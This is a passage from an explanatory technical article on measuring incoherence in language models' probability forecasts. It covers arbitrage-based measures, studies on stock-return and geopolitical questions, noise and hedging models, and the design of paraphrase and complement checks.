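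- Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and
- Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The number t is the profit in the worst outcome. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many events.

In the bank example, the bettor does best by selling half a contract on "raises or cuts" at 0.45 and half a contract on "unchanged" at 0.70. These sales bring in 0.575. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.075. Selling contracts on raise, cut and hold separately earns only 0.20/3, or about 0.067, because the stake is split three ways. This profit is smaller even though the three answers sum to 1.20, compared with 1.15 for the two used above.

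Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. The bettor buys a third of a contract on each part for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a contract on the whole for 0.2722. If the return falls in either part, the bettor receives a third on that part and owes a third on the whole. If it falls outside both, no contract pays. In either case, the bettor keeps the 0.0111 difference between the sale and purchase prices.

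The arbitrage profit also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the model's answers coherent, where size means the largest change to any single answer. In the stock example, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes the three answers coherent, and no smaller adjustment would work.

We can see why the two numbers are equal by treating the bet as a game. The bettor chooses stakes, and an opponent chooses a probability distribution π over the outcomes to minimize the bettor's expected profit. If the bettor moves first, the opponent can do this by putting all the probability on the bettor's worst outcome. The bettor's best result is then the arbitrage profit.

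Now let the opponent move first. The coherent price of the contract on event i is (Mπ)ᵢ, so the model's price is wrong by |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|. The bettor has only one contract to place and will put it all on the event with the largest error. The opponent's best choice is therefore the distribution that makes the largest error as small as possible, and that error is the distance to the nearest coherent set. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that the order of play makes no difference here, because the expected profit is linear in both the stakes and the probabilities. So

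max over b of the worst-case profit = min over π of maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

For the bank, the distribution π = (0.100, 0.275, 0.625) gives probabilities within 0.075 of all five answers, and no distribution has a smaller maximum gap. A profit of 0.075 therefore means that every coherent set of probabilities differs from at least one of the answers by 7.5 percentage points or more.

### A market whose prices move

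Another way to keep the profit finite is to let prices respond to trades. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a program that raises its price for a contract as people buy it. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ gains ln(p₁/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 18 cents if the event happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't. Their measure of incoherence is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the prices of a group of related questions.

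For an event and its negation, suppose the model's answers are p and q and the trader moves the prices to x and 1 − x. The trader's total profit is

- 2 ln x − ln[p(1 − q)] if the event happens, and
- 2 ln(1 − x) − ln[(1 − p)q] if it doesn't.

Raising x increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the worst case is best when the two are equal. Setting them equal gives x / (1 − x) = √(p(1 − q)) / √((1 − p)q), and substituting this x into either expression gives the measure:

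V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They sum to 0.995, so V is about 0.010, and the trader moves the event's price to 0.449. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of complement pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles.

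For a complement pair, Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit is |p + q − 1| / 2. The table shows both measures. They use different units, so only values in the same column can be compared.

| Answers for an event and its negation | Sum minus 1 | Profit with fixed prices and limited stakes | Profit in the logarithmic market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | +0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
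| 0.89 and 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | +0.90 | 0.45 | 1.66 |
| 1 and 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 | Unlimited |

The measures give different results for answers near 0 and 1. With fixed prices, answers of 0.89 to a question and 0.01 to its negation are exactly as incoherent as 0.50 and 0.60. In the logarithmic market, they are more than five times as incoherent. Paleka and colleagues find it counter-intuitive to treat the two pairs alike, with good reason. A probability of 0.89 leaves an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the answer to the negated question puts that chance at 1%. The difference could be very important to someone insuring against the event not happening. The other pair puts that chance at 50% and 60%, which would seldom lead to different decisions.

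For small gaps, V is approximately (p + q − 1)² / (4p(1 − p)), so a gap counts about 25 times as much when p is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. Because the gap is squared, the logarithmic measure also gives little weight to small gaps in the middle of the scale. However, a few extreme answers can dominate an average, and a single pair with p = q = 1 makes the average infinite.

The choice of events affects the measures differently too. Andrews and Sarkar's bettor searches the whole set of questions for the best opportunity, so adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it. Profits from sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. If a model answers 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, and gives the same answers for a second, unrelated event and its negation, the profit is 0.05, the same as for one pair, because the bettor gains nothing by dividing the stake between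 the pairs. In the logarithmic market, the profits from the two pairs add up to 0.020.

Paleka and colleagues score small groups of questions, each built to test one of ten logical relations, and average the scores. This method makes it easy to identify the relations that models tend to violate, but it can't detect a contradiction that appears only when several groups are combined. The relations include conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a recession if the bank raises its rate. A trade on a conditional question is cancelled if the condition isn't met.

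### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar used their measure to test 15 models on stock returns. They drew two stocks for each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. Most of the detailed experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It was released shortly before this period, so it could not have memorized the returns.

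Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but normally left out the company's name. The next day's return was divided into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The researchers asked for the probability of each event in a separate conversation, to four decimal places. Once a coherent forecaster has set the probabilities of three of the ranges, the other 11 probabilities follow.

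GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit of the 15 models, 0.002. Its answers were typically within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, which is close enough for most purposes. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on only six. Rounding to four decimal places could not explain even these small discrepancies, because it can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, had an average profit of 0.199, which puts at least one answer in a typical set about 20 percentage points from any coherent forecast. (Models with lower profits also tended to be more accurate.)

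Incoherence was greater when the questions linked two stocks or several days. For two stocks, the researchers asked the 14 questions about each stock and another 16 about both together, such as whether both returns would be below −1. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024. Part of this rise may come from having more questions, since adding questions can never lower the profit.

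They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four joint questions. In the linked sets, the joint events covered every way the first stock could end up in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, the joint events came from different ranges, so their probabilities had no such required total. The average profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

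Coherent answers to the linked sets must satisfy an extra equation, so these sets reveal incoherence that the dispersed sets miss. The difference doesn't mean that the model answered linked questions less carefully, since it answered each question separately, with no information about how the researchers would group them. A low score on a few loosely related questions is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

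### What changes the score

Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the same 14 events.

| Change | Average profit compared with the standard procedure |
|---|---|
| Prompt states how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Prompt tells the model to count them itself and start from the proportions | Much higher |
| Prompt names the company | Slightly higher |
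| Prompt names the company and adds a news headline | Much higher |
| An event and its complement in one prompt | Lower |
| Two less closely related events in one prompt | Higher |
| All 14 events in one prompt | Almost zero |
| Up to five answers averaged for each question | Slightly lower |

The two changes that involve counting had opposite effects, although both direct the model to the same proportions. This is probably because a model given the counts starts from the same numbers in every conversation, while one that has to count 60 returns may make different mistakes each time. The headline could have a similar effect if the model interprets it differently from question to question. Adding information, even relevant information, can therefore make a set of answers less coherent.

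Averaging helped little because there was little random variation to remove. For 95% of the questions, all five answers were identical.

The researchers added to the prompt one of seven short, irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note of optimism about the stock and from an admittedly uninformed guess that "the probability is around 70%". Notes that mentioned a phone battery at 70% or having had coffee that morning also increased incoherence.

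The same note accompanied every question, so its guess of 70% can make the answers incoherent. Suppose the guess moves each answer a twentieth of the way towards 0.70. The probabilities of the four ranges, which should sum to 1, would then sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 1.09. A bettor who sold a quarter of a contract on each range would make 0.0225, about 11 times the standard profit of 0.002. A remark can therefore make a set of forecasts noticeably incoherent even if it barely changes each one. This does not explain the effect of mentioning coffee, which suggests no particular number.

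To show that the method works when nobody can yet check the forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years later. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the average for next-day forecasts, with no clear trend across the three dates.

All these results concern stock returns, where a model can base its answers on a list of past numbers. Andrews and Sarkar tried most of the variations on only one model, which they had chosen because it seemed unusually coherent in earlier trials, so other models might react differently.

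### Separate conversations and shared ones

The near-zero profit for 14 events in one prompt raises the question of whether the same happens with ordinary forecasting questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with questions about politics, business and technology. They had ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

- Two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.
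- An event and its negation should get probabilities that sum to one.
- A stricter threshold should never get a higher probability than a looser one. Each of these scenarios had six thresholds.

They questioned Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. One version of the test asked each question in a separate conversation, and the other asked related questions one after another in a single conversation, with the earlier answers still visible. The table shows some of Gemini's answers from the separate conversations and the profit from one contract on each question.

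| Questions | Answers | Bets | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election / a candidate who is not a Democrat wins | 0.50 and 0.55 | Sell both | $0.05 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date / does not | 0.35 and 0.88 | Sell both | $0.23 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 / at least 75% | 0.60 and 0.80 | Buy the 70% contract, sell the 75% one | At least $0.20 |
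| At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan / the death toll reaches four figures | 0.03 and 0.10 | Buy at 0.03, sell at 0.10 | $0.07 |

The Donbass bets work because control of 75% implies control of 70%. If Russia controls at least 75%, both contracts pay and the payouts cancel out. If it controls between 70% and 75%, only the contract the bettor bought pays, which adds a dollar to the profit.

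For almost every combination of model and requirement, answers given in separate conversations violated the requirement in more than half of the scenarios. When the answers were given in a single conversation, violations fell sharply for all three models, to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply basic rules of probability but don't carry one consistent set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

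The violation rates overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, reasoning that a bettor can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. But at the settings they used, identical prompts can produce slightly different answers, so a gap of one percentage point may mean very little. Each threshold scenario also has 15 pairs of answers that can be in the wrong order, and one misordered pair counts as a failure. Some questions were also not exactly equivalent. A court can temporarily "block" a rule and never "strike down" the rule, so it may be reasonable to give those two questions different probabilities.

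The drop in violations within a conversation is harder to dismiss, because both versions used the same questions. It probably comes from the model using its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar's results are consistent with this. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when they put an event next to its complement, and less coherent when they put it next to a less closely related event. A second question seems to help when the model can work out one answer from the other, not merely because it adds context. A model may therefore be hard to exploit in one long conversation but easy to exploit across many short ones.

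### The objection that models do not bet

Language models that answer questions usually have no money and place no bets, so nobody can exploit them. Andrews and Sarkar accept this and describe the profits they calculate as measures of incoherence, not financial returns. The equality between profit and distance supports this reading, because the same number can be described without bets, as the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent.

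The objection has more force against the claim that a model *ought* to be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic Dutch book argument concludes that a person's degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. De Finetti's theorem is only one of its premises. The argument also assumes that having a degree of belief is linked to regarding certain bets as fair, and that being open to a sure loss is a fault. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that the link to bets ties beliefs to preferences, which may have no bearing on whether a belief is reasonable. A person who refuses to gamble can still have contradictory beliefs. If that link is doubtful for people, it is more doubtful for a model, which may have no preferences.

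Another argument for coherence appeals to accuracy instead of money. James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, even if they never bet. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether this reason applies to language models.

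They distinguish irrational things from *arational* things, such as toasters, to which standards of rationality do not apply. In their view, a state counts as a belief only if it is defective whenever it is false. A model trained only to predict text has no beliefs by this standard, even if it contains an accurate representation of the world, because that representation's function is to predict what people write. People write contradictory things, so a good text predictor should reproduce the contradictions, and requiring it to be coherent would conflict with its purpose.

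Most models that people use have had further training, in which human raters reward helpful and truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can give a model's internal states the function of being true. Joyce's argument would then apply to the model as it does to people. They also propose measuring a model's degree of belief by comparing how likely it is to assent and to dissent when asked whether a claim is true. Their definition deliberately doesn't require the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation to sum to one, so that a model can have beliefs and still be incoherent.

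Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may be false. The argument seems stronger for a model that developers train on real outcomes to forecast accurately. But the original training on text also continues to influence the model. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or correctly imitating contradictory text, and its answers alone don't show which. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose coherence the researchers control.

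Incoherence can cost someone money even if these questions remain unsettled. Suppose one department of a company asks a model how likely the central bank is to raise or cut its rate, another asks how likely the rate is to stay unchanged, and the two answers add up to 115%. Each department then protects itself by buying a contract that pays $1 if its event happens, at any price up to the model's probability in dollars. The company could spend as much as $1.15 to be sure of getting $1. Here the company makes the bets, but a model that makes decisions itself could lose money in the same way, though only if its decisions follow the probabilities it states.

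### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' decisions are consistent with the probabilities they state. It used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same information and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

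A cautious doctor and a bold one can reasonably make different decisions based on the same probability, so the researchers didn't assume that the model valued any particular outcome. They tested two consequences that should hold for almost any values, as long as the stated probability is the belief behind the decision.

If the stated probability includes all the model's information about a patient's condition, its decision should add none. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 0.30 probability of having a condition but diagnoses it in only one group. If the condition turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions must reflect information that its probabilities left out. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task.

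Yamin and colleagues predicted patients' true conditions from the models' stated probabilities, then added the models' decisions to see how much the predictions improved. Adding the decisions reduced the squared error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and by 15% for Llama. These averages are imprecise, and for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the data are compatible with no improvement.

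The other consequence is that as the stated probability rises, a model's choices should shift towards those that make more sense for a patient who has the condition. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the evidence was compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the requirement.

Stated probabilities are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to what these models do. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were coherent, using the law of total probability as Potash did. They split the possibilities by a patient attribute that the prompt left out. The language models' discrepancies were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Language models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well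 on this one.

A model whose stated probabilities allow a Dutch book, and so a sure profit for a bettor, might still make decisions that no bettor could exploit, because its decisions also draw on information missing from those probabilities. Nor do coherent stated probabilities guarantee coherent decisions. For a model that trades or buys insurance, a more direct test would be to offer it each of the bets in a separate conversation and see whether it accepts them all.

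## Telling framing effects from noise and faulty questions

Answers can fail a coherence check for reasons that have little to do with how a question describes an event. A model may give a different number each time it is asked, or avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. The questions may also not be logically related in the way the tester assumed. These causes produce different patterns of answers, and a tester can often tell them apart by asking a few extra questions.

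### Random errors that do not cancel

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts assume that people judge a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. For each case there is a small chance, d, that they misread it, taking an occurrence for a non-occurrence or the reverse. If the event happened in a share P of the cases, the average estimate is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

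The two kinds of misreading are equally likely for any one case, but they do not cancel overall. A rare event has many non-occurrences to mistake for occurrences and few occurrences to miss, so its estimate rises. With d at 0.1, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average and one of 0.90 becomes 0.82. This is the same pull towards 0.5 as in the earlier formula for cautious answers, with λ equal to 1 − 2d. Each of the n parts of a partition adds its own d, so the total becomes

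(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

The judged probabilities of a complement pair (n = 2) still sum to one on average. Those of finer partitions sum to more than one, as they did for the doctors, traders and lawyers, so a sum above one can't by itself establish an unpacking effect.

However, the noise model can't explain every such total. In the model, no average answer can fall below d, and the Tel Aviv physicians gave death in hospital an average probability of 14%. So d was at most about 0.14, and noise could raise the sum of their four average probabilities to about 1.28 at most. The actual sum was 1.64, so more than half of the excess over 1 needs another explanation.

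### Identities that separate noise from other errors

A probabilistic identity is a combination of probabilities that must equal zero. In the noise model, each answer contributes d, so the expected value of an identity is the number of terms added minus the number subtracted, all multiplied by d.

| Identity, which should equal zero | Expected value with noise |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
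| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d |

Costello and Watts tested the balanced identity in the first row on 83 people, who judged how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. The identity's average value was 0.66 on a 100-point scale, close to the 0 that probability theory requires. But people rated "A and B" above one of its parts in 49% of cases, and "A or B" below one of its parts in 51%. These errors would be unlikely to cancel if people used an unrelated rule of thumb for each question.

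In a second experiment, the same identity averaged −3.90 and another balanced one averaged +3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got −0.01, but each average was about three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind it as independent. A later version of the model adds extra noise, Δd, to judgments about "and" and "or". The first identity then has an expected value of 2Δd(P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is usually not zero.

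### Hedging from a small sample

The same averages can come from sensible caution. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people recall or imagine N cases and then adjust the result, because a small sample can be misleading. Someone who pictures a single throw at a coconut, and sees it hit, shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. If the event happens in S of the N cases, the person reports

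(S + β) / (N + 2β),

as though β extra cases had gone each way. With β at 1, the single successful throw gives 2/3 instead of 1. The average report is again (1 − 2d)P + d, where d = β / (N + 2β).

On this account, people accept some incoherence in exchange for better estimates from few cases. The two models predict the same average answers for single events, "and" and "or", so the identities in the table cannot be used to distinguish them. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, where two experiments with 143 participants favoured the sampler. They also differ in how much answers vary, since the sampler allows very few answers near 0 or 1, whereas misreading still produces some. The evidence on variation was mixed, and which model did better depended on how many cases Zhu and colleagues allowed people to imagine.

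Sampling can also produce real unpacking effects. A list such as "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" may change which cases come to mind first. Common examples would then raise the estimate, and rare ones could lower it by starting the search where it is less likely to find other cases. A partition total above one may therefore reflect both a pull towards 0.5 and an effect of the description.

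### GPT-4 and the human pattern

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested these identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 12 pairs of weather events and 12 pairs of political or social events, such as Greece leaving the European Union and Britain leaving it by 2025. They asked each model to estimate the probability of the single events and their combinations, then computed eight identities from the answers.

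The results resembled those from people. Balanced identities came out near zero, those with one extra positive term came out above zero, and those with two extra terms deviated further. The larger model in each family deviated less. Zhu and Griffiths also asked every question five times with random word choice switched on. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. The sampler predicts this pattern because the variance of its answers is NP(1 − P) / (N + 2β)².

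Neither result is strong evidence about the mechanism. As Zhu and Griffiths note, a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce a similar pattern of identities, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The pattern in the variation is weak evidence too, because any set of numbers between 0 and 1 has little room to vary when its average is close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that learning to predict the next word is a form of implicit Bayesian inference, which would make the pattern a general feature of language models.

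Results from newer models do not support that. In the noise model, the total for four parts exceeds one by 2d. In the experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 could see some of its earlier answers, and its totals for four combinations of winners differed from one by only 0.001 on average, so its d could hardly be more than 0.0005. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities deviated in the opposite direction to the noise model's prediction.

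### What the noise model explains in Jev's answers

Jev's three labels summed to 1.14, which looks more consistent with the noise model. Li and colleagues did not fit the model to their data, but their averages allow a rough test. Under the model, the expected error at a true probability P is (1 − 2d)P + d − P, or d(1 − 2P). Single labels have an average probability of 1/3, so their average error should be d/3. Complements average 2/3, so their average error should be −d/3, whether the question says "not X" or lists the other two labels.

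Setting d/3 equal to the observed 0.047 gives a d of about 0.14. The prediction for both complement forms is then −0.047.

| Average error | Predicted | All items | Premise-hypothesis pairs | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | +0.047 | +0.047 | +0.045 | +0.050 |
| "Either Y or Z" | −0.047 | −0.043 | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| "Not X" | −0.047 | +0.007 | +0.029 | −0.029 |

The model fits the first row because that row determined the value of d. It correctly predicts the second row in both sets of items but fails on the third, mostly on the premise-hypothesis pairs, where Jev overrated negations that the model predicted it would underrate. Negations look almost unbiased overall (+0.007) only because errors in opposite directions cancel.

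The fit also holds only for averages. If every answer followed the formula with d at 0.14, all would lie between 0.14 and 0.86, at most 0.36 from one half. Jev's answers to plain and negated statements were on average 0.337 from one half, and a few were 0.01 or 0.99. Complement pairs should also sum to one at every level of confidence. Jev's sums exceeded one by about 0.13 when its confidence in the plain statement was lowest and by 0.01 when it was highest.

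The pull of Jev's answers towards the middle does not look random. Answers to two identical requests differed by 0.012 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.011. In the Bayesian sampler, a d of 0.14 with β at 1 implies about five imagined cases per question, which would give repeated answers a standard deviation of about 0.15. Matching Jev's variation would take roughly a thousand cases, with a β of about 200 to keep the pull as strong. The misreading model would also need about a thousand cases. A fixed compression towards the midpoint describes Jev's behaviour more simply than random error does.

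### A lean towards "yes"

A bias towards "yes" can also raise a partition's total above one. If a model adds a constant c to every answer as well as compressing them, a complement pair sums to 1 + 2c and an n-part partition sums to 1 + (n − 2)d + nc. A tester can estimate c from the complement pairs and then use the partition to find d.

For Jev, the result depends on the wording of the complement. With the lists, c is 0.002 and d is about 0.14, so almost all of the partition's excess comes from compression. With the negations, c is 0.027 and d is only 0.06, so more than half of the excess comes from the lean. Both calculations reproduce the same total of 1.14, so a researcher who had tried only one wording would have had no reason to doubt the result.

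Five possible causes have different consequences when each acts alone.

| Cause | Same question repeated | Complement pair sums to | n-part partition sums to | List minus packed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation around coherent answers | Varies | 1 on average | 1 on average | 0 on average |
| Fixed pull towards 0.5 | Stable | 1 | 1 + (n − 2)d | 0 |
| Lean towards "yes" | Stable | 1 + 2c | 1 + nc | 0 |
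| Packing, as in support theory | Stable | 1 | 1 or more | 0 or more |
| Questions omit an outcome of probability g | Stable | 1 − g | 1 − g | −g |

The last column shows no effect of compression on the unpacking test because it assumes that lists and packed descriptions are pulled equally toward one half. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people consider fewer cases when a question contains "and" or "or", because each case takes longer to check. If this gives lists an extra pull of Δd, the judgment for the list minus the judgment for the packed description becomes Δd(1 − 2P), which is negative when P is above one half and positive when it is below.

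This matters for Jev's reversed unpacking effect because the complements averaged 2/3. An extra pull of 0.15 on lists would produce the observed gap of −0.050. But that pull would not explain why plain statements, which contain no "or", seem as compressed as the lists. A better test would include packed events with probabilities well below one half. For those events, extra compression should make the list's probability higher than the packed description's, whereas a general tendency to underrate lists should make it lower.

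### The repeat-noise floor

Even a coherent model will fail some checks if its answers vary when a question is repeated. The repeat-noise floor is the deviation that such a model would show from this variation alone. Li and colleagues estimated it by asking Jev every question twice. For each pair of a statement and its negation, with answers p and q, they took the absolute change in p + q between the two rounds and divided it by √2, because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one sum. They then averaged the results over all pairs.

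Jev's deviation was 0.064, and its floor was 0.013. Averaging each pair of repeated answers reduced the deviation only to 0.063. Qwen's token probabilities had a deviation of 0.293 and a floor of 0.006 on the 20 items that Li and colleagues repeated. Random variation therefore explains little of either model's incoherence. But the floor captures only errors that change from one call to the next, so a model that misreads a question the same way every time has a floor of zero.

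A model's forecasts typically vary by a small but not negligible amount when the same question is repeated. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four models on predicting whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, and ran 150 of the forecasts six times each. The median standard deviation was about two percentage points for every model. With independent errors of that size, the two probabilities in a complement pair would differ from a sum of 1 by about 0.023 on average, even if the forecaster were otherwise perfectly coherent.

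The median hid how much the stability of forecasts varied in DeepSeek, one of the four models. Across repeated runs, 43% of its forecasts never changed, but 21% jumped between 0% and 100%. A complement pair made from such answers could sum to 0%, 100% or 200%. It therefore helps to look at each question's repeats as well as their average.

Averaging repeated answers also changes what the test measures. Imel and Qi describe a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, whether asked about a claim or its complement. Both averages are 0.5, so they sum to one. But a single pair of answers sums to 0.4 or 1.6 half the time, so its sum differs from one by 0.3 on average. Averages are more useful for finding a systematic framing effect, though someone who asks each question once will get the larger error.

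Counting violations exaggerates the effect of noise. Suppose a coherent model gives an event a probability of 0.30 and a narrower event 0.28, and each answer has random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The narrower event will get the higher probability about 24% of the time. A high violation rate can therefore occur because the two probabilities are close, while the average signed gap would still show the correct order.

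### Paraphrases as a control

Paraphrasing a question can show how much the answer depends on incidental wording, which repeating it verbatim can't. Imel and Qi wrote two versions of each claim and two of its complement, keeping all the numbers in the prompt the same. They compared the average change in probability between versions with the average amount by which the summed probabilities of a claim and its complement differed from one.

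If each wording shifted its answer by an independent random amount and nothing else went wrong, p + q − 1 would vary as much as the difference between two paraphrases, and the expected ratio would be about one. Imel and Qi's ratios of two to ten therefore suggest that something more than incidental wording affected their three small models. A bias towards "yes" is one possible cause. It shifts both paraphrases equally, so it cancels out of their difference, but it counts twice in the sum for a complement pair.

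It is still unclear how much of Jev's deviation from coherence comes from wording. Li and colleagues cite an informal audit of Jev on topic classification in which the summed probabilities of complement pairs differed from 1 by 0.016, no more than the answers changed when questions were paraphrased. They measured a deviation four times as large, but on different material, so the audit doesn't settle the question.

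A paraphrase works as a control only if it has the same meaning as the original question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) says that the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring should stay constant across prompt variants. If one version asks for a percentage and another for a choice between "likely" and "unlikely", a difference between the answers could come from the wording, the format or both.

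A reasonable design is to word each of 100 events in three ways and its negation in three ways, then ask each version three times, for 1,800 calls. Differences between repeats measure random variation, and differences between versions measure sensitivity to wording. If the probability implied by the negations still differs from the one given for the events after averaging over versions, there is evidence of a framing effect.

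### Are the questions really complementary?

A coherent model will fail a complement check if the two questions don't cover every outcome exactly once. "Will Ann finish before Ben?" and "Will Ben finish before Ann?" leave out a tie and a race that neither finishes. If those outcomes have a combined probability of 0.08, the correct probabilities for the two questions sum to 0.92. When questions overlap, the sum exceeds 1. For example, the answer to both "Will the price be at least $100?" and "Will it be at most $100?" is "yes" if the price is exactly $100.

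Imel and Qi avoided such gaps by inventing 24 small worlds, each with two possible outcomes, such as a switch being on or off or a whole number being odd or even. They confirmed with a program that exactly one of the two descriptions could be true. No human raters checked the wording, so a model could still have understood a sentence differently. Questions about real events need more care because deadlines, sources and definitions can allow a third outcome.

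To avoid leading negative questions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) pairs "Is it true that …?" with "Is it false that …?". The second form also allows a further test, because it negates the question without changing the description of the event. If a model gives different answers to "Is it false that the rate will change?" and "Is it true that the rate will not change?", the wording of the negation is part of the problem.

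A model may also misunderstand complicated negatives. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 groups of reworded logic questions, all checked and corrected by people. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the groups overall but on only 50% of those with nested negation. Asking it to reason step by step did not change the overall figure. The questions had definite answers, so uncertainty about an event can't explain the failures.

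A tester can check for misunderstanding directly by telling the model what happened and asking whether the statement came true. For example, the tester can ask whether "the rate will not change" comes true if a bank cuts its rate by a quarter of a point. A model that gets this wrong has misread the question, so its probability for that question is weak evidence of how it judges the event.

### When a different wording gives different evidence

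Some changes in wording ought to change the answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short situation and asked how likely a statement about it was. Other calls added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain seem less likely. One version introduced the added sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that".

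Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings. When the models learned the new sentence as a fact, their probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. When they learned it as hearsay, the probabilities moved reliably less in 13 of the 15 combinations, with a difference of 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen model.

A model can coherently change its probability less when told that someone said something than when told that it is so, because the report is weaker evidence. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.80 without the festival and 0.40 with it. If there is a 75% chance that the speaker knows, and the remark is otherwise uninformative, the probability of rain should be 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50, a fall of 30 points instead of 40. Jhang had no correct update size to compare against and so does not say whether the models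 moved too much or too little.

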